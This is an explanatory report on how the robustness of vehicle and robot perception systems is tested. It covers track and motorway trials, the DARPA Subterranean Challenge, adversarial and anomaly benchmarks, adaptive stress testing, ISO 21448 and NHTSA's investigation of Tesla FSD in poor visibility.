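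In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, Perez, Aparicio and colleagues investigated how much of this comes from the sensors. They mounted a camera and a radar on a car and compared their output with reference positions accurate to 2 centimetres. At night, the camera detected targets much less often and misjudged their distance and speed more, while the radar's performance hardly changed. The camera also detected the target car less often beyond 100 metres when that car was turned at an angle, so a robustness layer meant to test a car's decisions partly tests its perception.

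Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning control software instead of buying better sensors. The camera's results at night make this doubtful, and the study included no rain or fog. It also did not vary the targets' appearance, because detectors learn from real people and cars. They may no longer recognise a dummy as a person when it wears unusual clothes, even if they would recognise a real person dressed the same way. This problem affects most track tests.

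### Staged crashes on a closed motorway

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi closed a motorway and put 36 cars through six staged emergencies with their driver assistance switched on. Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the trials. In one, the car ahead swerved away to reveal a stopped car. Others involved roadworks, a car cutting in from a slip road and a dummy boar running across the carriageway. Two took place at night, one with a truck jutting into the lane beside roadworks and the other with an unlit car standing across two lanes. None took place in rain or fog. Dongchedi also ran 26 cars through nine city scenarios, all in daylight and good weather.

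Each car normally had one attempt at a scenario and either passed or failed. The cars passed 44 of 183 motorway runs (24%) and 103 of 233 city runs (44%), according to ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi's ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025). No car passed everything. (Electrek's headline mentions 216 crashes, which is 36 times six, but there can't have been more than 139 on the motorway.)

Two Teslas did best on the motorway, each passing five of the six scenarios using only cameras. Although both had the same system, the Model X failed at the roadworks and the Model 3 hit the boar. Similarly, the Aito M7 got past the truck at night, but the more advanced M9 did not. Electrek found this inconsistency worrying.

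We should expect inconsistent results from single attempts, though. Suppose two identical cars each avoid a crash 70% of the time in every scenario. The chance that their results match in all six is less than 4%. The differences suggest that these systems are unreliable in such emergencies, but are poor evidence that one model is better than another.

Some bloggers also questioned whether the tests were fair, saying that speeds and following distances differed between cars, and others suspected that testers had interfered or blocked sensors. In *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (2025), Luo reports Dongchedi's reply that conditions were standardised and that the results apply only to these scenarios. Following distance matters because at 100 km/h an extra 10 metres gives a car about a third of a second more to react. It is fair to count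 a short gap against a car if its own software chose the gap, but not if the testers did.

Electrek's accounts show that the cars were not all tested in the same way. In some of the harder motorway scenarios, Dongchedi ran only the best car from each brand, which probably raised the pass rate. A Mercedes dropped out after the boar broke its radar. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes the Model 3 driving into a cycle lane at a roundabout and then getting a second try.

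It is slightly unclear who ran the test. EVMagz says Dongchedi and the state broadcaster CCTV released the results jointly, but Luo reports that CCTV later edited its post to remove the reference to a partnership. A year later, regulators approved a mandatory national safety standard for driver assistance, as Gasgoo reported in *China issues safety requirements for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

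### The DARPA Subterranean Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a robotics competition from 2018 to 2021 to speed up the development of robots that can search underground. *ArtPlanner* (2023) lists three kinds of site: human-made tunnels, urban underground spaces and natural caves. DARPA planned a qualifying event, or circuit, for each. It cancelled the cave circuit because of COVID-19, and the team CSIRO Data61 held its own event in Queensland caves instead, according to *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022).

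Teams sent their robots into courses they had never seen, and no team member could go in. The sites were dark, and some had narrow passages with many small steps. Dust and smoke can blind cameras and lidar underground, as some of the SubT-MRS recordings show. Rock also blocks radio, so robots dropped relay nodes to stay in contact. A robot beyond the last relay had to operate on its own, and its discoveries scored no points until they reached the base station outside.

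Each course contained hidden objects that DARPA called artefacts, such as a dummy survivor, a source of carbon dioxide or an electrical box. A team earned one point for reporting an artefact's type correctly and its position to within 5 metres. The position was often harder to get right because errors build up as a robot travels. A robot whose position estimate drifts by 1% of the distance covered is 5 metres out after 500 metres.

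DARPA limited the number of reports so that teams couldn't score by guessing. In the circuits, teams had an hour to find 20 artefacts. *NeBula* (2021) gives the report limit for the circuits as 25, while *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* (2021) gives it as 40. The final allowed 45 reports for 40 artefacts.

The final took place in September 2021 in the Louisville Mega Cavern in Kentucky, on a purpose-built course that combined all three kinds of site. Eight teams competed with real robots, and *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes a parallel contest in simulation. After two 30-minute preliminary runs, a single 60-minute run decided the prize. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) gives the scores.

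| Team | Artefacts scored, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 |
| MARBLE | 18 |
| Explorer | 17 |
| CoSTAR | 13 |
| CTU-CRAS-NORLAB | 7 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 2 |
| Robotika | 2 |

The tie-break favoured the team that had scored its last point earlier. CERBERUS, whose ground robots all had legs, scored its last point with more than a minute left, and CSIRO Data61 scored its last with less than 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million.

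Even the two best teams missed 17 of the 40 artefacts, and not all failures came from darkness or smoke. CoSTAR had lost access to its laboratory and robots during the pandemic. According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), the team hadn't integrated its hardware well enough, and some of its robots explored successfully while the system recorded no artefacts. Only its second preliminary run went as planned, when its robots covered 1.63 kilometres and scored 11 points, 55% of those available. In the prize run it scored 33%.

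The scores also depended on a human supervisor at the base, who could watch the robots' video and send them instructions. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) reports that seven of MARBLE's 18 points came from video images and that the supervisor intervened manually five times. Radio contact was better than the team had expected. With worse contact, MARBLE might have lost several of those points even if its robots had navigated just as well.

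The competition therefore tested things that a recording or a simulator usually leaves out, such as batteries, cables, radios and tired operators. But the score combined their effects, so a team that did badly had to work out the cause from its own records.

### Five navigation models on two robots

*Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that shows more about why robots fail. The researchers tested five published models that steer a robot using only camera images, without training them further (a zero-shot test). The robots were Bunker, which runs on tracks, and Spot, which has four legs.

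At each site, a person first drove the robot along the route while it took pictures at regular intervals. The model then had to repeat the route. It compared the current camera image with the stored pictures, picked the closest match and headed for the next picture in the sequence. When the closest match was the last picture, it signalled that it had arrived.

There were five routes:

- a corridor of 3.7 metres, ending at a cardboard box
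- 6.2 metres of stairs, with two staircases that looked the same
- a 28-metre loop around an office
- a 20-metre route in an arena, out of one door, past two open doors and in at the next
- 19 metres across a snowy car park

The table shows how often each model signalled arrival, followed by the average distance left to the goal when the run ended.

| Model | Corridor | Stairs | Office loop | Arena | Snow |
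|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 3/3, 0.3 m | 3/3, 1.0 m | 5/10, 9.5 m | 2/3, 0.9 m | 3/3, 1.1 m |
| ViNT | 3/3, 0.4 m | 3/3, 0.4 m | 9/10, 3.5 m | 2/5, 3.1 m | 3/3, 10.0 m |
| NoMaD | 0/3, 0.6 m | 3/3, 0.5 m | 8/10, 7.2 m | 5/5, 8.0 m | 3/3, 10.8 m |
| NaviBridger | 1/3, 0.6 m | 3/3, 1.5 m | 1/10, 17.2 m | 3/5, 11.2 m | 3/3, 4.8 m |
| CrossFormer | 0/3, 1.7 m | not tested | not tested | 5/5, 10.6 m | not tested |

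In the snow, all four models signalled arrival every time, but ViNT and NoMaD were on average about 10 metres short of the goal, roughly half the route. In the arena, NoMaD and CrossFormer also signalled arrival in every run while still far from the right door. Guerrier and colleagues think the models confuse places that look alike.

Collisions were the other main failure. The tracked robot had no separate system for avoiding obstacles, and it hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. In the office, NaviBridger hit something in nine of ten runs, GNM in five, NoMaD in two and ViNT in one. Even in the short corridor, NoMaD and CrossFormer collided in every run. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few examples of collisions and recoveries. Spot's own controller prevented collisions, so on the stairs and in the arena the models failed by overshooting or getting stuck.

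The snow test measured how the models coped with a kind of place that was rare or absent in their training, rather than with bad weather in general. The researchers recorded the route at the car park, so the stored pictures also showed a snowy scene. The models therefore didn't have to match a summer picture to a winter one, which the localisation tests on repeated drives in Oxford and Pittsburgh required.

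GNM is the oldest and simplest of the five, and it came closest to the goal in the snow and the arena. Guerrier and colleagues suggest that newer designs have become more complex without enough extra training data. This explanation is plausible, but GNM also crashed in half its office runs.

In another corridor test, the researchers added motion blur or sun flare to the stored pictures but not to the live images. With blur, GNM signalled arrival in one run of three instead of all three, and ViNT in two of three. Both still ended less than a metre from the goal on average, so the blur seems to have affected recognition of the goal more than travel towards it.

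### What three runs can show

A robot that succeeds in all three of its runs could still be one that usually fails. A robot with success rate p succeeds three times in a row with probability p³. Setting p³ to 2.5%, the usual cutoff at each end of a 95% confidence interval, gives a p of 29%, so the interval for the robot's true success rate runs from 29% to 100%.

The same method gives these intervals for other results in the trial:

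| Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| 5 of 10 | 19–81% |
| 9 of 10 | 55–99.7% |

GNM reached its destination in all three runs with clear images, but in only one of three when the researchers blurred the images. This difference could easily be chance. If blur had no effect and four of the six runs were going to succeed, all three clear runs would succeed one time in five.

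Ten runs are enough to detect only large differences. In the office, ViNT signalled arrival nine times and GNM five. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in seven. NaviBridger signalled arrival once, and a gap at least as large as the one between it and ViNT would occur by chance only about one time in 900.

Conditions also need to stay the same from run to run, but outdoors they often change. Guerrier and colleagues note that changes in weather and light may have affected their measurements in the snow. Operators can hold visibility steady in a fog chamber, and robots can steer the car and the target along nearly the same paths each time on a test track. The final of the Subterranean Challenge had a single prize run, so nobody knows whether the same teams would have come first on another day.

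More runs would help, but they take a lot of time. Measuring a success rate of about 90% to within 5 points takes roughly 140 runs. If each run takes 15 minutes, including returning the robot to the start, testing one model at one site takes 35 hours. Testing five models at five sites would take more than 850 hours, not counting repairs.

Researchers can also learn more from each run by recording how close the robot got to its goal, not only whether it passed. In the snow, GNM and NoMaD each signalled arrival in all three of their runs, but GNM stopped an average of 1.1 metres from the goal and NoMaD 10.8 metres. That gap is more than twice the variation between NoMaD's own runs.

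## How adversarial and unmodelled conditions are tested differently

The fog chambers, test tracks and corrupted images described so far cover conditions that someone chose in advance. An attacker who wants a car to miss a pedestrian can choose different conditions, and an ordinary road can produce some that nobody thought of. Testers need other methods for both cases, and the resulting scores support different claims.

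### An average, a minimum and a missing list

Let f be a classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to chosen conditions as an average over a declared set of corruptions c, such as fog or blur:

corruption robustness = average over c of the probability that f(c(x)) = y

Robustness to an adversary is a minimum over perturbations δ, the changes an opponent may add to the image. Each change has to stay below some size, since an opponent with no limit could replace the whole picture:

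adversarial robustness = minimum over δ of the probability that f(x + δ) = y

This formula uses one δ for all images. Attackers usually choose a different δ for each image, and the score is then the share of images on which no permitted change causes an error.

Nobody can write a similar formula for unmodelled conditions, because nobody can list the conditions to average over or search through.

A toy classifier shows how far apart the first two scores can be. It detects pedestrians in images of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It adds up the brightness of half the pixels, subtracts the brightness of the other half, and labels the image "pedestrian" if the total is above zero. Suppose it is right on 95% of clean images and every total is at least 1,000 from zero. On 2% of the images, it is right and the total is more than 20,000 from zero.

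The tester declares three corruptions:

- Brightening every pixel by 20 levels adds the same amount to both halves, so the total stays the same (if no pixel is already close to white).
- Light fog that halves the contrast also halves the total, which leaves it on the same side of zero.
- Noise that moves each pixel up or down by two levels at random typically changes the total by about 200, which is 2 × √10,000. A change of 1,000 has a chance of less than one in three million.

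Accuracy stays at 95% under all three, so the corruption robustness is 95%.

An opponent may also change each pixel by two levels, but can choose the direction. Lowering every pixel that counts for the right answer and raising every pixel that counts against it moves the total by 2 × 10,000, or 20,000. Only the 2% of images with margins above 20,000 are still classified correctly. The attack moves the total further than random noise of the same size because its changes all push in one direction, while random changes mostly cancel out.

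A developer can use the 95% score to claim that the classifier will get about 95% of similar images right under these three corruptions at these strengths, but not to claim anything about a fourth corruption. The 2% score supports a critic's claim that, for 98% of the images, some almost invisible change would fool the classifier. It doesn't mean that such a change will ever happen by accident. The low score matters if somebody has a reason to attack the system and a way to do it, such as access to the image data or a sticker on a road sign.

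For this classifier, we can calculate the worst change exactly. For a neural network, testers usually have to search for it, and a search may find nothing because it was too weak. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that new attacks often defeat new defences quickly. A published accuracy under attack is therefore usually an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Photographs that fooled one network

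Some researchers search for failures in unaltered images. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs of 200 kinds of object from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist. They ran two versions of the network ResNet-50 on ten crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence, they deleted the photograph. They also limited how often the same mix-up could appear, then picked clear pictures by hand. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images.

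Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the first filter, 1,452 reached the shortlist, and 80 were included in the test set. The researchers estimate their own accuracy on the final images at about 90%, so people can still recognise most of them.

A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on normal pictures of the same objects. Other networks also did badly. The larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and the best result in the paper, from a network with a quite different design, was 28.2%. Pixel-level attacks often work only on networks similar to the one the attacker used, so it is notable that these photographs fooled every family of network in the study. The networks apparently share some bad habits, such as associating hummingbirds with the feeders they visit. (Networks trained on web-scale data have since scored far higher.)

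ImageNet-A falls between a test of chosen conditions and an adversarial test. Its photographs are real, so the failures could occur in ordinary use. But the researchers picked photographs that a network had misclassified, so the score doesn't show how often failures occur. The first filter kept only 11% of the dragonfly photographs, so a 2% score on ImageNet-A doesn't mean that a network misclassifies 98% of dragonflies.

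Selecting images that a model got wrong also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each get 20 of 100 photographs wrong, including 10 that both get wrong. On the 20 that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. On the 20 that B got wrong, the scores are reversed. The models are equally accurate on the full set, but the model used to select the images scores worse.

Taori and colleagues found evidence of this in ImageNet-A. On most of their natural test sets, accuracy rises steadily with accuracy on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet-A, networks less accurate than ResNet-50 all score close to chance, and scores climb steeply among more accurate networks. The change occurs at ResNet-50 because that network was used to select ImageNet-A's pictures, so a small improvement in ordinary accuracy can look like a large gain in robustness if it moves a network past ResNet-50's level.

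Experiments on text show that the rankings can become unstable. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the easy questions from four language tests, using each of 18 language models in turn to decide which were easy. On one test, most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, when guessing would get 33%. The scores were then so close that a few answers could change the ranking, which also varied with the choice of filter. Scores fell most for models built from the same base as the filter.

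The filters also tended to keep questions that human annotators had disagreed on. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced this risk by checking their photographs by hand, but hand-checking doesn't remove the bias against ResNet-50.

A carmaker might build a hard test suite from scenes in which its own software failed. The suite would be useful for checking whether the next version fixes those failures, but not for comparing the software with a rival's, because it leaves out the scenes that the rival's software handles worst.

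### Letting software look for crashes

Simulators allow a more elaborate search because the tester controls the other traffic, the pedestrians and the errors in the sensor readings. But a search for any crash succeeds too easily, since the tester can make an oncoming car swerve across the road too late for any driver to avoid it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for the most likely path to a failure. The tester first assigns a probability to each disturbance, such as a pedestrian hesitating or a sensor misjudging a distance. A learning algorithm then chooses disturbances step by step, and its reward is higher if the run ends in a failure and if the chosen disturbances were likely. The method works without knowledge of the tested system's internals.

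Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if the pedestrian hesitates (a 1 in 20 chance) while the sensor misjudges the distance (1 in 50). If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 1,000. The testing algorithm should select this path to failure, which engineers can do something about, over a sudden swerve with a chance of one in a million.

The method searches for failures as an adversarial test does, but it takes probability into account, which makes its results more relevant to ordinary driving. The results depend on how accurate those probabilities are. The method also finds single paths to failure, so it doesn't give the overall risk. If a car can crash in 5,000 other ways, each with a chance of one in a million, the combined risk is about 1 in 200, or five times the risk from the hesitating pedestrian. A crash may still be possible even if the search finds none. Mathematical verification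 can rule failures out, but usually only for simplified models of the system.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, while US regulators were developing it. They also ran it in parallel with the older system it was meant to replace and searched for near-collisions that only the new system would allow. Selecting cases by failure made sense here because the question was where the new system was worse. To decide which system was better overall, they would also need to search for near-collisions that only the older system would allow, and know how often each kind of failure occurs.

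*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to simulated cars. A search based on deep neural networks found more probable failures than the earlier tree search did, and found them more efficiently. For future work, the paper lists more realistic sensors and pedestrians, and a stricter definition of which events count.

How a failure is defined affects which crashes the search finds. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tends to find crashes the car couldn't have avoided, and often the same kinds repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a larger and more varied set of crashes, but the designer's own ideas about which crashes are interesting then shape the results.

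### Objects the developer hasn't seen

A tester can get closer to unmodelled conditions by keeping the test secret from the developer. Driving benchmarks mostly do this with objects that have no class in the training labels, such as a tiger or a sofa on the road. The system usually only has to mark the object's pixels and doesn't have to name the object or steer around it.

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* that if the ordinary images and the strange objects are both public, a developer can train a network to tell them apart. The network will do well on the test but may learn nothing about strange objects in general. They therefore publish only a few examples. One part of the benchmark has 30 public images and 1,000 hidden ones, all made by pasting objects such as cows and boats into street scenes from Cityscapes. Another has 100 public and 275 hidden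 photographs of real objects on real roads.

In a third part, software collects new objects from the web and pastes them into the street scenes. The organisers planned to renew this part every three months. Developers submit their programs instead of their programs' results, so the organisers can test an old program on objects collected after it was submitted.

The table gives average precision (0 to 100) for finding the objects' pixels.

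| Method | Web objects, March 2019 | Web objects, June 2019 | Real objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Low confidence in the usual classes | 23.6 | 23.8 | 2.9 |
| Extra "none of these" class | 52.9 | 56.8 | 10.3 |
| Dirichlet network, trained to spread its bets on unfamiliar pixels | 27.7 | 43.6 | 34.3 |
| Density of the network's internal features | 78.9 | 41.9 | 4.3 |

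The last method had the best score in March, but its score had fallen by almost half by June. In between, the organisers improved the pasting, for example by matching the objects' colours to the scene and adding blur. The other methods in the table held steady or improved, so the drop wasn't simply due to harder objects. Blum and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to visual appearance, and it had probably been detecting the pasting as much as the objects.

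Most of the methods did much worse on real objects, partly because the objects were small. The Dirichlet network held up best, with a score between its March and June results. The method with the fewest false alarms still had to flag 22% of ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the object pixels, which would make a car stop constantly. These results are from 2019, so newer methods may do better.

SegmentMeIfYouCan, a later benchmark that uses only photographs of real objects, has two main parts. According to the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer and colleagues, 2023), one part contains 100 test images from the web of things such as elephants, pianos and tents, some of them well away from the road. The other, the obstacle part, has 327 test images of objects that the organisers placed on roads in Germany and Switzerland. The organisers publish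 labels for only 40 further images. The obstacle part was still one of two widely used benchmarks that Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) analysed in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*.

Nearly all of these photographs show daylight and clear weather. Only 55 additional images show objects at night or in snow. A strange object is probably more dangerous in the dark than at noon, but these benchmarks contain little evidence about the combination.

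Testers can also make a common kind of object unfamiliar to a network by leaving it out of the training data. Bogdoll and colleagues describe one dataset that treats motorcycles, bicycles and trains as unknown, and another of more than 11,000 images that treats people as unknown. This provides many test images with little effort, but the tester has to be sure that the network hasn't learned about people from other data, which is not feasible if it was pre-trained on web images.

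### Novelties from another team

DARPA, which ran the Subterranean Challenge, kept test conditions even more secret in SAIL-ON, a research programme launched in 2019. Some teams invented novelties, and other teams built systems to cope with them without knowing what they were. Most of the tasks were games or simulations, so the results don't transfer directly to vehicles.

A typical trial started with ordinary rounds of the task. Then, at a point unknown to the system, something about the world changed for the rest of the trial. For example, objects might begin to obey slightly different physics. Testers scored detection and handling separately. For detection, the system had to report the change after it happened, without a false alarm beforehand. For handling, testers compared the system's task performance before and after the change.

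Scoring detection alone takes less work, because the tester only has to label each input as strange or not, but it leaves out what the car should do next. A plastic bag and a concrete block are both unfamiliar objects, but braking hard for the bag could cause a crash. A car can also respond correctly without flagging anything as unusual, for instance if it stops for whatever its lidar detects in its path. Adding detection can even make handling worse. In Fishyscapes, adding the "none of these" class cut the network's score on ordinary street scenes from 80.3 to 70.4.

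Under the strict definition, an unmodelled condition is one that neither the developer nor the test designer had listed. Critics can correctly object that no test built in advance meets this definition, because a tester has to choose the novelty. Somebody had to think of the elephant, find a picture of it and decide that it counts.

Developers can prepare a system only for conditions they know about. If they did not know what a test would contain, the test measures how the system copes with a surprise, even if someone else planned it. With enough independent novelties, the test also supports a limited prediction. If a system copes with all 20 novelties in a test, and they are a fair sample of what the test team would invent, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 14% of the team's other inventions.

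The prediction doesn't extend to real roads, because people tend to invent novelties that are easy to imagine and build. The June results from Fishyscapes show a related danger. Every object was new, but the same software had pasted them all, and a program could detect the pasting. Tests of this kind are a better guide to surprises than a published list of conditions, as long as the organisers keep replacing the novelties and changing how they make them.

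### Detectors in bad weather and with faulty cameras

A car could also run a separate detector that flags whole images that look unlike the training data. In 2026, researchers compared nine widely used detectors on simulated and real driving images. They made the unfamiliar images automatically, using three weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack.

Detectors that measured how far an image's features were from those of the training images performed best overall and most consistently. Those that estimated how common such features were in the training data were nearly as good. Detectors that rebuild the image and check how much the copy differs from the original were less reliable, as were those that use generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce convincing images. Rebuilding may work poorly in fog because a smooth grey image is easy to copy.

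The Fishyscapes results are a reason for caution about this ranking. On that benchmark, a distance-based method fell from 50.4 to 36.5 when the pasting technique changed, and scored only 3.5 on real objects. The ranking is based on whole images while Fishyscapes tests single pixels, so a detector that recognises fog may be useless for finding a box on the road.

The 2026 comparison also counted every image with added weather as one the detector should flag. But a network can still be right about many images that look unfamiliar, as Guérin and colleagues showed with brightened photographs. A detector could therefore score well by stopping the car in fog that the driving software could handle.

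Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took features from large, general-purpose vision networks and estimated how common each image's features were. This method found unfamiliar images better than existing approaches and also identified images likely to cause errors in later stages. The second result is more useful for a car because the monitoring is meant to prevent errors.

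Camera faults also impair the detectors. In 2024, researchers tested leading detectors on driving images with sensor damage, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in every detector. Changing a single pixel, as can happen when an image sensor ages, sometimes altered a detector's performance noticeably. A carmaker should therefore repeat such tests with worn cameras, because a detector that worked in a new car may not work as well five years later.

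An attacker can also target the detector by making small changes to an unfamiliar image until the detector classifies it as ordinary. A detector that has passed every fog test may still fail against this attack.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 gives carmakers a way to organise these tests. It covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera that can't recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. Other standards cover broken components and deliberate attacks.

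The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Test, then fix the system or restrict its use | Keep, and enlarge |
| Unknown | Look for them | No action needed unless they turn up |

Testing is meant to make both known and unknown hazardous scenarios acceptably rare. Developers address known scenarios mostly by testing chosen conditions. They run a scenario, improve the sensors or software, and run it again. If that fails, they can exclude the scenario from the operational design domain, for example by not allowing the car to drive itself in heavy snow.

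Developers have to search for unknown hazards. They can drive long distances on varied roads, generate random scenarios in a simulator, use methods such as adaptive stress testing, and study what happens after the car goes on sale. Each hazard they find is added to the list of known hazards, so the list may grow for a while even though the car is getting safer.

We can estimate how often hazards with causes nobody has found yet will turn up. Suppose test drivers log 500 hazardous events and sort them by cause, and 10 of the causes occur only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides 10 by 500, so about 2% of the next hazardous events should have a cause that isn't yet on the list. The estimate no longer holds if the drivers move to a place with different conditions, such as from Arizona to Norway.

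This method needs events from ordinary driving. It doesn't work on crashes found by an adversarial search, because which crashes are found depends on the search. The method estimates how common the remaining surprises are, but not how bad they will be.

### Whether one kind of robustness brings another

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) defines robustness as preserving functionality under changing conditions. It lists several things researchers mean by the term, including resistance to attacks, coping with shifted data and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Because the term covers all of these, a developer who has improved one may be tempted to claim the others.

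A classifier that keeps 80% accuracy against the best possible attack of up to two brightness levels per pixel must keep at least 80% under random noise of that size, because the attacker could have chosen the same noise. High accuracy under random noise doesn't guarantee high accuracy under attack, as the toy classifier shows. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger changes such as thick fog, which alters most pixels by far more than two levels.

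A defence can fail against a determined attacker and still make a network steadier in ordinary use. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. On their sequences of slightly changing pictures, the network switched its answer 41% less often than it would have without the defence.

Evidence from video is more mixed. Taori and colleagues scored networks on the worst of several neighbouring frames, which resembles a small adversarial test using natural changes. On one set of videos, networks trained to resist attacks did better than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but the training lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on those frames. Both effects were smaller on a second set, where the networks beat the prediction by 4.9 points and ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 0.7 points.

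On ImageNet-A, training against attacks lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 1.7%. Both figures are so low that the drop means little, but a method that helped with these photographs should have raised accuracy.

Robustness to image corruption didn't carry over to ImageNet-A either. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks cut ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. The same kind of training raised its ImageNet-A accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Such training makes a network rely less on texture, which helps with noise and blur but doesn't prevent errors such as mistaking a feeder for a hummingbird.

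Even when testers choose the conditions, a network can improve on one test and get worse on another. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network, lowered one network's mean corruption error from 88.9 to 81.6 but made its answers less stable when a picture changed gradually.

Using a larger network comes closest to an improvement that helps everywhere. Larger networks made fewer errors on corrupted pictures, gave steadier answers on changing ones and scored higher on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger networks resisted attacks better. Larger networks are usually more accurate on clean pictures too, so some of these gains probably come from better general accuracy. But they are harder to run in real time on a car's limited hardware.

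## Failures of deployed vehicles in hard conditions

Crashes and recalls provide a check on tests in hard conditions. If testers choose the right conditions and measure the right things, their tests should already reveal the causes of failures on real roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies and publishes their recall filings, so outsiders can make part of this comparison.

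### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone to steer and brake while the driver supervises. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view is degraded.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system was switched on. The cars had entered areas with sun glare, fog or airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

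By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it may seek a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) gives the reasons for the upgrade. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD either did not detect the conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

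Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla says that FSD assists a driver who remains responsible. Its website states that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the cameras' trouble with glare. When someone posted on social media that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions".

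That reply is one of 15 public statements that the regulator asked Tesla to justify in July 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 numbered requests, with answers due by 12 August. The agency asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the degradation software. It also asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Fog barely weakens radar waves, so asking about it is reasonable, though the document's title doesn't prove that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

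Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the analysis now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million in 2024. It also describes an October 2026 crash in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway at night and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that the cameras had trouble seeing, so this crash shouldn't be added to the nine without more evidence.

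### Noticing poor visibility

NHTSA changed its description of the alleged defect during the investigation. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, and in 2026 a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver.

The accuracy scores in most hard test suites don't measure whether a system warns the driver when its cameras are impaired. The driver needs that warning during the drive and can't always detect the problem by looking outside. Low sun, for example, may blind a camera while a person with a sun visor still has a good view.

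Scoring the warning software by its accuracy would be a mistake too. Suppose a car makes 1,000 trips and its cameras lose their view on 20. A monitor warns the driver on 18 of those 20 trips and gives a false warning on 3% of the other 980, or about 29. It is right on 969 trips, so it is less accurate than a monitor that never warns the driver, which would be right on 980.

In the example, 29 of the 47 warnings are false, and drivers will soon find them annoying, so a developer may also be tempted to tone warnings down. NHTSA notes that in 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency has asked why, and has requested any studies of the effect on safety. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases.

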